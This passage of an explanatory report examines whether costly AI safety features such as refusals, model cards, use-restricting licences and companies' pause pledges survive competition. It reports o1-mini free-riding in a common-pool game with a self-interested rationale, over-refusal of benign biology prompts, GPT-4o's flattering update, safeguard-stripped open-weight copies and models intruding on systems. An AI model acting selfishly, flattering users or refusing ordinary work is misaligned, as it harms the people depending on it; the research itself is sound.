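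The researchers counted an agent as a free rider in any round where it contributed 5 tokens or fewer. By this measure, OpenAI's o1-mini was a free rider 69% of the time and o1-preview 51%. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Four conventional models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, were never free riders. One explanation o1-mini generated for its choice was that keeping everything would maximise its own payoff when nobody could punish it.

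The pattern was not uniform. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, free-rode 7% of the time at its low reasoning setting, never at medium and 30% of the time at high. The results for o1-preview and o3-mini's high setting come from a single run each, and all the models date from early 2025 or before. *SODE* (2026) found that reasoning models cooperated more, and defected later, when the prompt framed the game as a long one.

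Free riding also hurt the free riders. Agents running o1-mini earned an average of about 40 tokens per round, while those running GPT-4o earned about 48. A company running all its agents on one model would therefore have a reason to choose GPT-4o. A user adding a single agent to a group of GPT-4o agents might still have done better with o1-mini, but the experiment did not test mixed groups.

### From cooperation to safety features

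The common pool game approximates one kind of costly safety feature, restraint by AI agents that share a resource. Willis and colleagues' results suggest that a service shared by a handful of assistants could remain usable without outside help, while one shared by hundreds might not. A provider could also limit each user's requests, which would make restraint depend less on users' choices.

Refusals of harmful requests mostly benefit people outside the game. If each contribution in the public goods game still cost 1 but its entire benefit of 2 went to strangers, four careful users would earn less than four careless ones, and neither small groups nor conditional strategies would help. The simulation is therefore more favourable to cooperation than a real market would be to refusals.

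Incident reporting is closer to the original game because the companies that report can learn from one another. The leading AI developers are also few, so they would be more like a group of four than a group of 64. But a conditional strategy works only if its user can see whether others contributed, which is difficult when companies can hide their incidents.

The simulated users also had no regulators or courts. In the public goods game, a fine for each missing contribution would make contributing the more profitable choice if it exceeded 0.5 units in groups of four, or 0.97 in groups of 64. Agents might also agree on such penalties among themselves. *CoopEval* (2026) compared several ways of sustaining cooperation among AI agents and found that one well-designed contract proposal was often enough to get all of them to cooperate. However, agents drawing up a contract have no obvious reason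 to penalize harm to anyone outside it.

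## Do users leave models that refuse?

The simulated users in the last section cared only about earnings. Real users have other reasons to keep or drop a chatbot, and refusals are a common complaint. If refusals drive customers away, developers have a commercial reason to remove them, including the refusals of harmful requests that mostly protect strangers. The evidence comes from votes on pairs of answers, conversation logs, surveys, and a few loud user protests.

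### Votes against refusals

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a website that later became LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. Pasch kept the 49,938 comparisons that consisted of one prompt and two answers, so that later messages could not affect the vote.

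To find the refusals, Pasch first labelled 3,500 answers by hand. He called a refusal ethical if the model declined because the request seemed unsafe, illegal or inappropriate, and technical if it declined because it lacked the ability or the information, such as today's gold price. He counted refusals that gave both kinds of reason as ethical. He put answers that gave a warning but still attempted the task into separate categories, called disclaimers. He then trained a classifier on these labels and used it to sort the whole dataset. The classifier matched his labels on 88% of the answers held back for testing.

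| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Users punished ethical refusals more than technical ones, although both left them without an answer. After adjusting for the models involved and for the length and relevance of the answers, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered a model's chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, and a technical refusal by 21. He suggests that people accept a technical limit as a fact about the product but can take an ethical refusal as a judgement of their motives.

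Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer had a 9-point higher win rate, perhaps because longer refusals explain themselves or offer an alternative. A developer could therefore make refusals less unpopular by changing their wording, without weakening them. Disclaimers lost far fewer votes than refusals did, but they are a poor substitute because warning the user who requests a fraudulent email doesn't protect the person who receives it.

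Chatbot Arena votes record what the person asking wanted, and anyone else the answer might harm has no vote. Voters see each refusal next to another model's answer, while an ordinary user may never learn that a different model would have helped. Voting is also free, and voters have chosen to spend time testing chatbots, so their preference for one answer over another is weak evidence that users would cancel a subscription.

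### Why better answers can carry a refusal

Refusals are rare, so even a large penalty for each one can lower a model's overall win rate only slightly. Suppose a model refuses 1% of prompts and each refusal lowers its chance of winning by 30 percentage points. Its average loss is 0.01 × 30, or 0.3 points. If its answers to the other 99% of prompts win 2 points more often than a rival's, it still comes out about 1.7 points ahead. Pasch's figures imply a loss of similar size. Ethical refusals made up 2.7% of answers and won 28 points less often than ordinary ones, a loss of about 0.75 points for the average model.

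Biologists call the equivalent process hitchhiking. A slightly harmful gene can spread if it sits close to a very useful one on the same chromosome. But a developer that kept the quality and dropped the refusals would also gain the 0.3 points.

However, such a small advantage changes market shares slowly. If 0.3 points of win probability meant 0.3% slower growth in each period, a careful variant that started with half the market would still have 48.5% after 20 periods, compared with 27% in the earlier example, where the disadvantage was 5%. Over that time, a better model from either developer would probably change the shares much more. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, used LMArena votes to estimate why users were better off with the models of July 2025 than with those of a year earlier. Improvements in intelligence accounted for 61% of the gain for the average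 user and 71% for coding. Most of the rest came from style, such as tone, readability and formatting.

In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) found that proprietary models refused more often than open-source ones but held larger market shares because their answers were better. They fitted a discrete choice model to data from LMArena. Such a model infers from people's choices how much they value each feature of a product, and predicts what they would choose if the features changed. Theirs covers whether a user makes a risky request and which AI model gives the best response after accounting for the chance of a refusal.

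Kireyev and Vitorino found that proprietary models' refusals let weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same moderation policy, the open-source models would lose that advantage, and the market could become more concentrated.

This can happen in the logit, a standard discrete choice model. Each AI model has a value V to the user, and its share is e^V divided by the sum of e^V over all available models. In an invented market with one proprietary and one open-source model, 90% of prompts are ordinary and 10% are risky. On ordinary prompts, V is 1 for the proprietary model and 0 for the open-source model. A refusal lowers a model's V by 2.

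| Who refuses risky prompts | Proprietary share of ordinary prompts | Proprietary share of risky prompts | Proprietary share overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the proprietary model | 73.1% | 26.9% | 68.5% |
| Both models | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Neither model | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The proprietary developer would gain 4.6 points by dropping its refusals, and the same amount from a law that made its rival refuse too. A careful developer with the better product therefore has a selfish reason to support such a law. Kireyev and Vitorino treat the resulting market concentration as a drawback to be weighed against the gain in safety.

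The example also shows that a model that refuses risky prompts can dominate a market without protecting many people. When only the proprietary model refuses, it receives more than two thirds of all prompts, but 73% of the risky ones go to the model that answers them. Someone planning a fraud needs only one model that will answer, and may find it among the altered copies of open-weight models, so for this kind of feature, adoption share overstates how much protection survives.

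### Refusals that protect nobody

Many refusals protect no one. A model may decline to write a harmless joke about a politician or to explain how to kill a process on a computer. Researchers call this over-refusal, and it annoys users as much as a justified refusal would.

In Pasch's data, 70% of ethical refusals responded to prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool had not flagged as harmful. Some of those prompts asked for light-hearted jokes or for ways to cheat in video games. Refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% of comparisons and refusals of flagged prompts won 11%, rising to 15% when the prompt sought help with something illegal. Even the better figures are low, so users rarely reward a refusal, but they resent it less when they can see the reason. (An unflagged prompt is not always harmless, because the tool misses some dangerous requests.)

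The share of refusals that are unnecessary affects whether justified refusals last. In the earlier example, a model refuses 1% of prompts and loses an average of 0.3 points as a result. If 70% of those refusals are unnecessary and the developer eliminates them, the model refuses only 0.3% of prompts and loses 0.09 points, while protecting other people just as well. Pasch's figures show a similar split, with refusals of unflagged prompts accounting for almost three quarters of the total loss.

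Some models refuse many harmless requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research prompts sorted into tiers by risk. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the prompts in the benign tier, and Anthropic's models refused every prompt in the dual-use tier, which covers research with both peaceful and dangerous applications. Anthropic's models gave safety policy as the reason for 2,218 of their 2,223 refusals, which suggests a filter on the whole subject more than a judgement about each request.

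A refusal rate alone is therefore a bad measure of carefulness, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful requests and be useless. Comparing two models requires both the share of harmful requests and the share of harmless requests that each refuses. On the biology prompts, these two rates for Opus 4.7 were 100% and 76.6% if dual-use requests count as harmful, though many of them are not.

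A biology laboratory that met so many refusals would have good reason to buy a different model, even if it worried about bioweapons. The developer could respond by training the model to tell dangerous requests from benign ones, or by loosening the filter. Loosening the filter is quicker, but it would also remove justified refusals. Pressure against over-refusal can therefore lead a developer to refine a safety feature so that it drives away fewer customers, or to weaken the feature until it is gone.

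### Do refusals end conversations?

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this as a natural experiment. In logs from two public chatbot sites, he compared how often users sent another message after a model refused a risky prompt and after it answered a nearly identical one. For example, one request for a cartoon plot appeared ten times word for word, and GPT-4 Turbo refused it nine times and answered it once.

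He obtained precise estimates for 13 samples, each covering one model on one set of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the user's chance of continuing by between 3 and 17 percentage points. In the other six, he found no clear effect. Simply comparing users who were refused with those who were not would have exaggerated the effect, because people who send risky prompts tend to stop early anyway. For Koala-13b, an open-source model, the gap shrank from 21 points to 3 when he adjusted for the prompts.

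The penalty for a refusal varied over time and between groups of users. It fell from 17 points for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 13 for November 2023 and 10 for January 2024, even though both later versions refused more of the riskiest tenth of prompts (42% and 26%) than the March version did (11%). For GPT-4o, the penalty was 7.6 points in ordinary traffic but only 2.9 in a sample of only risky prompts. For the November 2023 version, short refusals had a larger penalty than long ones (16.6 points against 9.6), which agrees with what Pasch found in the votes.

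Here too, the average loss across prompts is much smaller than the loss per refusal. The November 2023 version refused 16% of the risky prompts in Kireyev's sample, so refusals reduced continuation by about 2 percentage points across all those prompts, and by less across all the model's traffic.

Users who continue after a refusal are not always satisfied. In one sample of GPT-3.5 conversations, users seemed more likely to continue after a refusal, but the difference was not statistically significant once Kireyev accounted for repeat users. Of the messages they sent after a refusal, 78% repeated or escalated the original request. Some of these users are presumably the people refusals are meant to stop, and a developer may not want to keep them as customers.

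Kireyev measured whether people left a conversation, which is closer to real behaviour than a vote, but someone who leaves after a refusal may return to the same product the next day. The sites offered free access and attracted enthusiasts, and developers have since replaced most of the models. He warns against applying the numbers to consumer products, whose operators could run the same analysis on their own logs.

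### What people choose a platform for

If refusals drove large numbers of people away, permissive chatbots should have many regular users. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 US users of AI assistants in June 2026 and defined a person's primary platform as the one they used for most of their tasks.

| Platform | Used in the past month | Primary platform |
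|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.7% | 58.2% |
| Gemini | 77.4% | 25.4% |
| Copilot | 35.0% | 4.1% |
| Claude | 34.1% | 7.0% |
| Grok | 19.9% | 1.8% |

Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a permissive content policy and offers the closest thing to a test of whether users leave models that refuse. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed users in late 2025 and asked them to rate nine possible reasons for adopting each chatbot. Grok was the only chatbot for which content policy was the highest-rated reason. Yet in Zou's survey, only about one in eleven people who had used Grok in the past month relied on it as their main assistant. People may choose a permissive model for particular requests but use other models for the rest of their work. The evidence is thin, since only 26 people rated Grok in the *Beyond Benchmarks* survey, and Grok differs from its rivals in many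 other ways.

Refusals bother people. When Awan and colleagues asked for the most frustrating limitation of AI chatbots, 15% of the answers concerned censorship or excessive filtering, second to made-up information at 22%. They recruited mainly through technology forums, so their respondents were probably heavier users than most. Of those who gave complete answers, 82% used at least two platforms. A person with two chatbots can take a refused request to the other one without cancelling either subscription, in which case the more careful developer loses only that prompt.

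Claude may keep users despite its refusals because of its quality. Zou found that it was the main tool for 33% of coding tasks, close to ChatGPT's 39%, although it was the primary platform of only 7% of users. Claude's users were also slightly more likely to pay than ChatGPT's (34% against 32%). Programmers seldom ask about pathogens, though, so most would never encounter the biology refusals that *RefusalBench* recorded.

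Among people who ranked both companies' products for trust, 59% put Claude above ChatGPT. Zou was studying whether users trusted a provider with their own sensitive information, which is a private safety benefit, so the result is not clear evidence that users reward caution. Claude was among the three most trusted platforms for 76% of its users, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but did not use it. Using Claude may build trust, or people who already trust it may be more likely to use it, and a single survey cannot separate the two.

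Zou also estimated how much users would pay for safety features that protect the users themselves. Respondents chose between hypothetical subscriptions that differed in price and in how the company handled conversations. They valued a promise that no human would read their conversations at $11.20 a month, the absence of sponsored answers at $6.46, and a promise not to train on their conversations at $2.97. Price was still the most common reason for a choice. The experiment did not include refusals or any other feature that protects people other than the user.

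One of the results may even count against such features. Human reviewers can help a company catch people who use its model for fraud or violence. If customers will pay more to keep reviewers out than for any other promise Zou tested, a developer that uses them will find its model harder to market, and a rival can advertise that it does no such monitoring.

### Complaints and protests

Users can also change a product without leaving it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version praised almost anything its users said. People shared examples online, exposing a fault that user ratings had not revealed, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company later explained that users in its trials had liked the new version, and that extra training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

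In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a more capable model. Many users protested, and the company soon brought GPT-4o back. Caoui attributes this to a lasting preference for the older model's style. In April, by contrast, users had pushed OpenAI away from something that many of them had enjoyed at first.

OpenAI yielded to complaints both times before market share could have shifted much. Complaints can therefore influence a developer faster than the gradual losses in the two-variant example, and they can work for or against a safety feature. But these complaints came from users and concerned how the model treated them. A fraud victim is unlikely to know which model wrote the email, and therefore which developer to complain to.

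The reported departures from ChatGPT in March 2026 were different because users objected to OpenAI's conduct towards others. They said they were leaving over the company's agreement with the US Department of Defense. Most had nothing to gain personally, so the protest is evidence that some customers will go to some trouble to punish behaviour they consider wrong. The free-rider argument predicts that few will, and it is hard to say how many did. Three months later, ChatGPT was still the primary platform for 58% of users in Zou's survey, but she had no earlier survey to compare this with.

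Gains by rivals also do not prove that users have left ChatGPT. Research that the University of Maryland (2026) reported in April described the market for AI assistants as "far less zero-sum" than people usually assume. When the whole market is growing, a competitor can add users while ChatGPT loses few or none. People who use several assistants can also delete one app in protest, do more of their work in another, and reinstall the first a month later.

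The protest concerned a public agreement that a single company had signed, and customers could easily switch to comparable products. Most safety decisions don't meet these conditions. Customers could punish a developer for shortening its tests or loosening its refusals only if someone measured the change and published the result.

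## What is lost when open-weight models are copied

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update within days because ChatGPT runs on computers the company controls. A developer that sells access to a model keeps the weights and can change or shut off the product for every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that power on release. Users run their own copies, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall those copies.

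Anyone can also alter a copy. Some developers of closed models let customers adjust a model on the developer's servers, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the developer can detect customers who use this service to remove safeguards and cut them off. With open weights, the developer can do neither. Downloaded weights also don't include any filters the developer runs alongside its own copy. The developer's safety tests apply only to the version it tested, and no one has to test altered versions before people use them.

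Weaknesses may survive copying better than safeguards do. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that prompts designed to trick an original model work better on its derivatives than prompts designed for unrelated models do.

Each person who alters a copy decides whether to keep its refusals, its licence and its documentation. A safety feature can therefore disappear from a family of models even if users never preferred the models without it.

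### Family trees

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied how features pass from one model to the next. They collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Many records name the model that the new one was built from, so the researchers could draw family trees. They treated each model's record, which lists its licence, languages and task, as its DNA. They also collected model cards, the pages that explain what a model does, how to use it and where it fails. They did not test how the models behaved, so their results are not direct evidence about refusals.

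Models in the same family had more in common than models picked at random. But two models fine-tuned (trained further) from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random changes would produce the opposite. Suppose a parent has ten traits and each of two children changes a different one. Each child then shares nine traits with the parent but only eight with its sibling. If both children make the same change, they still share nine traits with the parent but share all ten with each other. Laufer and colleagues concluded that changes are frequent and tend to go in the same direction.

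Across 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models, 15% of derivatives had a different licence from their parent, usually a less restrictive one. The researchers ranked the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted these changes, and 84% of the changes were from an earlier licence to a later one. Most of the licences near the start were restrictive, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models. Gemma's licence bans certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the same terms. Derivatives that dropped it most often took the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, neither of which bans any use.

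A parent's model card was on average about twice as long as its child's. A parent with 500 children presumably counts 500 times in that average, so a few heavily copied models with long cards may account for much of the difference. About 30% of derivatives had cards whose wording showed that software had written at least part of them.

The family trees are also incomplete. Model authors report parentage voluntarily, and nobody checks it. *modelDNA* (2026) cites an estimate that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face list no parent.

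### Selection and loss in copying

A feature can become rarer through selection, when people make more copies of models that lack it, or through loss in copying, when people leave it out as they copy a model that has it. Price's equation, used earlier to separate changes between groups from changes within them, can also separate these two processes.

In the table, half of all models start with the feature, and the shares refer to the newest generation of copies.

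| | Copies of each model with the feature | Copies of each model without it | Copies that keep the feature | Share after one generation | Share after five generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection against the feature | 1 | 2 | All | 33% | 3% |
| Loss in copying only | 2 | 2 | Half | 25% | 2% |
| Selection for the feature, plus loss | 3 | 1 | Half | 38% | 27% |

The feature declines in every case, even when models that have it are copied three times as often. Selection alone would then have raised its share from 50% to 75% in one generation, but half of the copies lose the feature, and the share settles at 25%. If fewer than a third of copies kept the feature, it would die out even with this advantage.

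A website that automatically carried a parent model's safety information over to its derivatives could prevent loss in copying. It would do little against selection, because people would still make more copies of the models without the safety feature.

Laufer and colleagues measured loss in copying by comparing child models with their parents. They suggest that market and behavioural pressures towards openness explain the drift in licences. That may be right, but they did not test whether child models with permissive licences or short model cards attracted more copies.

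Losses also matter less if few people use the later generations. Some of the family trees run to almost 40 generations, but *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that only 7% of downloads went to models that were two or more rounds of alteration away from an original.

### Is documentation a costly safety feature?

A careful model card takes time to write and partly benefits strangers, who are safer if users know where a model fails. However, documentation may also attract users. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 66,909 models on Hugging Face. The median card had 451 words among the most-downloaded 10% of models and 234 among the least-downloaded 80%. The two groups overlap a good deal, and a random model from the popular group has a longer card than a random model from the other group about 65% of the time.

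Popular models' cards also contained more code examples and more links to papers, which mainly help the person using the model. The comparison cannot show that longer cards cause downloads, since a well-known company may write long cards and attract users for other reasons. In a more direct test, *What's documented in AI?* (2024) added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found a moderate association with higher weekly downloads.

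Safety information does not seem to attract downloads in the same way. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models. Almost all had a model card, 75% had some safety-specific content and 21% referred to an acceptable use policy. The number of safety-related terms in a card explained less than 1% of the variation in downloads. That number depended more on who had made the model. Meta and Google used many safety-related terms, while the cards for Alibaba's Qwen models had relatively few.

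Counting terms is a crude way to judge safety information, and a sample of very popular models cannot show why other models are less popular. Still, the evidence suggests that instructions and examples have a private benefit, while safety warnings neither attract many users nor drive them away. Warnings fit the definition of a safety-costly feature because they take their author some time to write, but that time seems too short to affect adoption. Their survival would then depend mostly on whether people bother to copy them.

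### Licences that restrict use

A licence that bans harmful uses is a clearer example of a costly safety feature, because it protects others by limiting what users may do. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from models to the applications that developers built with them. Developers kept only 0.4% of the licences with use restrictions, compared with 92% of permissive licences. In 35.5% of all steps from model to application, they replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones.

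Developers' habits could explain this pattern more simply than strong selection against restrictions does. About 91% of all application licences in the study were permissive and 0.2% restricted use, so developers who chose a licence out of habit, without looking at the model's licence, would have produced almost the same survival rates. If they did choose this way, applications barely inherit licences, and Lewontin's third condition fails at this step.

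Application developers also drop things that take almost no effort to keep. Even permissive licences require anyone who redistributes a work to include its copyright notice, usually a few lines of text. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) looked at cases where the original work had complete licence documents. Only 28% of models preserved the notices of the datasets used to train them, and only 6% of applications preserved the notices of their models. Neglect is a more likely reason than competition, since omitting a notice doesn't make a product cheaper or better.

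Restrictions can still spread along with a popular model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that licences with acceptable-use policies had gained share of downloads, mostly from licences without restrictions. So the original developers' choices may have spread restrictions while the people making derivatives were removing them. This could reverse as Qwen becomes the most common basis for derivatives. Most Qwen models have permissive licences, and Chae and colleagues found that neither their licences nor their model cards mention Alibaba's usage policy.

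Even a licence that stays attached to copies of a model protects people only if someone enforces it. Chae and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to monitor what others do with their models.

### Counting altered models

Some people alter models to remove their safeguards. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, counted 3,471 such models released between January 2024 and March 2026, which others had repackaged about 2.4 times each. About 89 new ones appeared each month until November 2025, and about 338 a month after that.

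These numbers show that removing safeguards is common, but not that it helps a model spread. They count uploads, so a model that nobody uses counts as much as one with a million users. The average of 2.4 is also hard to interpret without the same figure for unaltered models, which are routinely repackaged too. *EvoCache* (2026) examined downloads in one widely used file format and found that 61 of the 100 most popular language models were available from at least two independent publishers. If unaltered models of the same age and size were repackaged five times each, the altered ones would be at a disadvantage.

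The faster pace since November 2025 could reflect growing demand, and the votes against refusals suggest some demand exists. But altered models may also have become easier to make and install, so their number could rise quickly even if the share of people who wanted one stayed the same.

### How much people use open-weight models

Open-weight models together handled about a third of all tokens on OpenRouter by late 2025, according to *State of AI*, which described the balance between open and closed models as an equilibrium. That balance probably did not last, given how far the share of the leading US developers' closed models had fallen by July 2026. In the week ending 22 November 2026, Chinese models handled 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, according to *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global, 2026). Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight,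 but the two categories are not the same.

TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* gives direct figures for another service, run by the software company Vercel. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the models researchers used in their papers.

| Where | When | Measure | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Late 2025 | Tokens | About 33% |
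| Vercel's gateway | April 2026 | Tokens | 13% |
| Vercel's gateway | August 2026 | Tokens | 56% |
| Vercel's gateway | August 2026 | Spending | 14% |
| Research papers that used one model family | 2026 | Papers | 44% |

In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) calls all measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, reports more than 40 trillion tokens a day from customised models alone, while OpenRouter's entire traffic averaged 30 trillion a day in late November. OpenRouter also misses many users of closed models, because companies often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, as JDN notes in *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026).

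Even perfect figures would not show whether models with weaker safeguards were winning, because an open-weight model can have stronger safeguards than a closed one. Price is a more obvious reason for the growth. The Vercel figures imply that tokens from closed models cost nearly eight times as much on average as tokens from open-weight models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) also cites evidence that the balance between open and closed models in one marketplace shifts with their relative prices and capabilities.

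### Measuring an adoption advantage

To find out whether removing safeguards helps a model spread, researchers would have to compare altered models with unaltered copies of the same original. The copies would need to be similar in age, size, price and ease of installation. If the altered version grew from 1,000 weekly users to 1,500 while the unaltered version grew from 10,000 to 15,000, the altered version's share of their combined users would stay at 9%. If it grew to 2,000 instead, its share would rise to 12%, which would be evidence of an advantage.

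The researchers would also have to follow later copies to see whether the safeguards disappeared because fewer people copied the version that had them or because people removed them from the copies. They could not rely on developers to report correctly which model theirs came from, but tools such as *modelDNA* can infer this by comparing samples of the weights.

Usage would be harder to measure. Download counts include automated requests by software, and Wu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.36) between a model's downloads and the number of people who had liked it. Someone who downloads a model once and runs it at home every day for a year may count as a single download.

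## What AI companies did with costly commitments under competition

A company that keeps its model's weights private decides which safeguards survive, unlike the developer of an open-weight model. The leading companies have published promises about which safeguards they will maintain and when they would stop developing a model. Between April 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic weakened some of these promises, kept others at considerable expense and made new ones. The companies' documents are the best record of what changed but weaker evidence of why, since companies prefer to give reasons that reflect well on them.

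### Erosion or a race to the top?

Many critics of the industry expect AI companies to keep a safety promise only until competition makes that difficult. A company that stops to fix a safety problem falls behind its rivals, and may not make the world safer, because those rivals will release similar models anyway. Executives who care about safety can then conclude that they would do more good by continuing to compete, so they rewrite the promise shortly before they would have to keep it.

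Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, as saying that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives". The article also shows how quickly a rival can replace a company that refuses. Early in 2026, Anthropic would not let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department stopped using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide models for classified networks, which ChatGPT users protested against. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns.

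Anthropic's founders hoped that competition could push AI companies toward safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, describes a "race to the top", in which one company shows that it can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so its rivals have to compete on safety too.

Recruitment could help spread responsible practices between AI companies. When candidates join Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few candidates do so. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that some candidates may praise a practice just to get hired, which would mislead rivals about its importance.

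Suppose a practice costs a company $10 million a year and attracts five researchers, each worth $3 million a year to the company. The company gains $5 million a year, so rivals have a reason to copy the practice. Once they all have, it no longer gives any company an advantage, but a company that dropped it alone would lose its five researchers, so the practice can last. It would not last if it cost $20 million a year, or if researchers could not tell which companies had dropped it.

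Will Rinehart argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026) that competition has already improved safety. Rinehart, who wrote the piece for the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, says the pressure to release new models gave companies a strong incentive to build better tools for alignment, which means making models behave as intended. One such tool is Petri, an AI agent that puts another model through realistic conversations and tries to provoke deception, sabotage or flattery. A separate model then scores the results. These scores let engineers treat alignment like any other technical target, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored better during 2025.

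Rinehart's evidence shows that alignment scores improved while companies competed, but it does not show that competition caused the improvement. He notes that xAI was "a different story altogether", although it faced the same rivals. Much of this progress also has a private safety benefit, because a model that deceives its users or sabotages their work is a bad product. Rinehart says the trend is not guaranteed to continue as models become more capable. He wrote in April 2026, before several companies' models broke into other organisations' systems that summer.

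Other critics accept that customers push companies to fix the problems they notice. If a model becomes unreliable, users complain, its developer hurries to repair it, and rivals must match the improvement. But customers cannot see whether a company skipped a test for bioweapons. It is also unclear when, or whether, a race to the top will lead the slowest company to catch up. Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. Mowshowitz adds that a company that races to build powerful AI in order to set a good example also encourages others to race.

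### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out which safeguards its most capable models need. In April 2025 the company added a provision that lets it lower those safeguards if a competitor releases a model with dangerous capabilities and does not protect it comparably. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision and other parts of the new framework.

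These safeguards mainly protect possible victims, but they lose OpenAI users and slow its releases. If a rival's model will help someone make a weapon, OpenAI's refusal protects fewer people than before. The refusal still hurts OpenAI's business at least as much, and possibly more, because users can now go elsewhere.

Safeguards could still decline generally even if OpenAI must stay more protective than the careless rival. Suppose three companies have safeguards that score 8 out of 10, and a fourth releases a model that scores 3. If all three had adopted OpenAI's provision, each could drop to 4 and remain more protective than the fourth. The condition about overall risk is stricter, because three companies relaxing together might add substantially to the danger even if one alone would not, but each company would judge its own case.

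OpenAI wrote the provision specifically for the case of a careless competitor, so the best explanation for it is that the company anticipated competition. The provision shows what OpenAI was prepared to do, but in 2026, as its models became more dangerous, the company strengthened its safeguards instead. Ten months after OpenAI added the provision, Anthropic made some of its own commitments depend on what rivals do, though it may not have been imitating OpenAI.

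### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The pledge mainly protected the public, but Anthropic would have borne the cost of any pause, whatever its competitors did.

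Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of its own, and that some companies later built filters like its own against bioweapons requests. California, New York and the EU have since begun to require such frameworks by law. This imitation is the best evidence for a race to the top, but a company can publish a framework or add a filter without letting a rival overtake it.

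Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and replaced the unconditional pledge with narrower ones. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model as needed while the company has a clear lead. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors are containing catastrophic risk, it also promises to delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It makes no such promise for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is when it would lose the most by pausing.

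The new version also puts the race to the top in writing. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. If careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this has not happened yet. It also does not address the possibility that rivals would slow down in response to a credible promise, as they do in one of the formal models of the AI race.

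Anthropic gave technical reasons as well as competition. It had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible" in a report. Under the original pledge, though, being unable to build a safeguard was a reason to pause. The technical difficulties might therefore soon have forced the company to stop, which it was unwilling to do because of competition. According to Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

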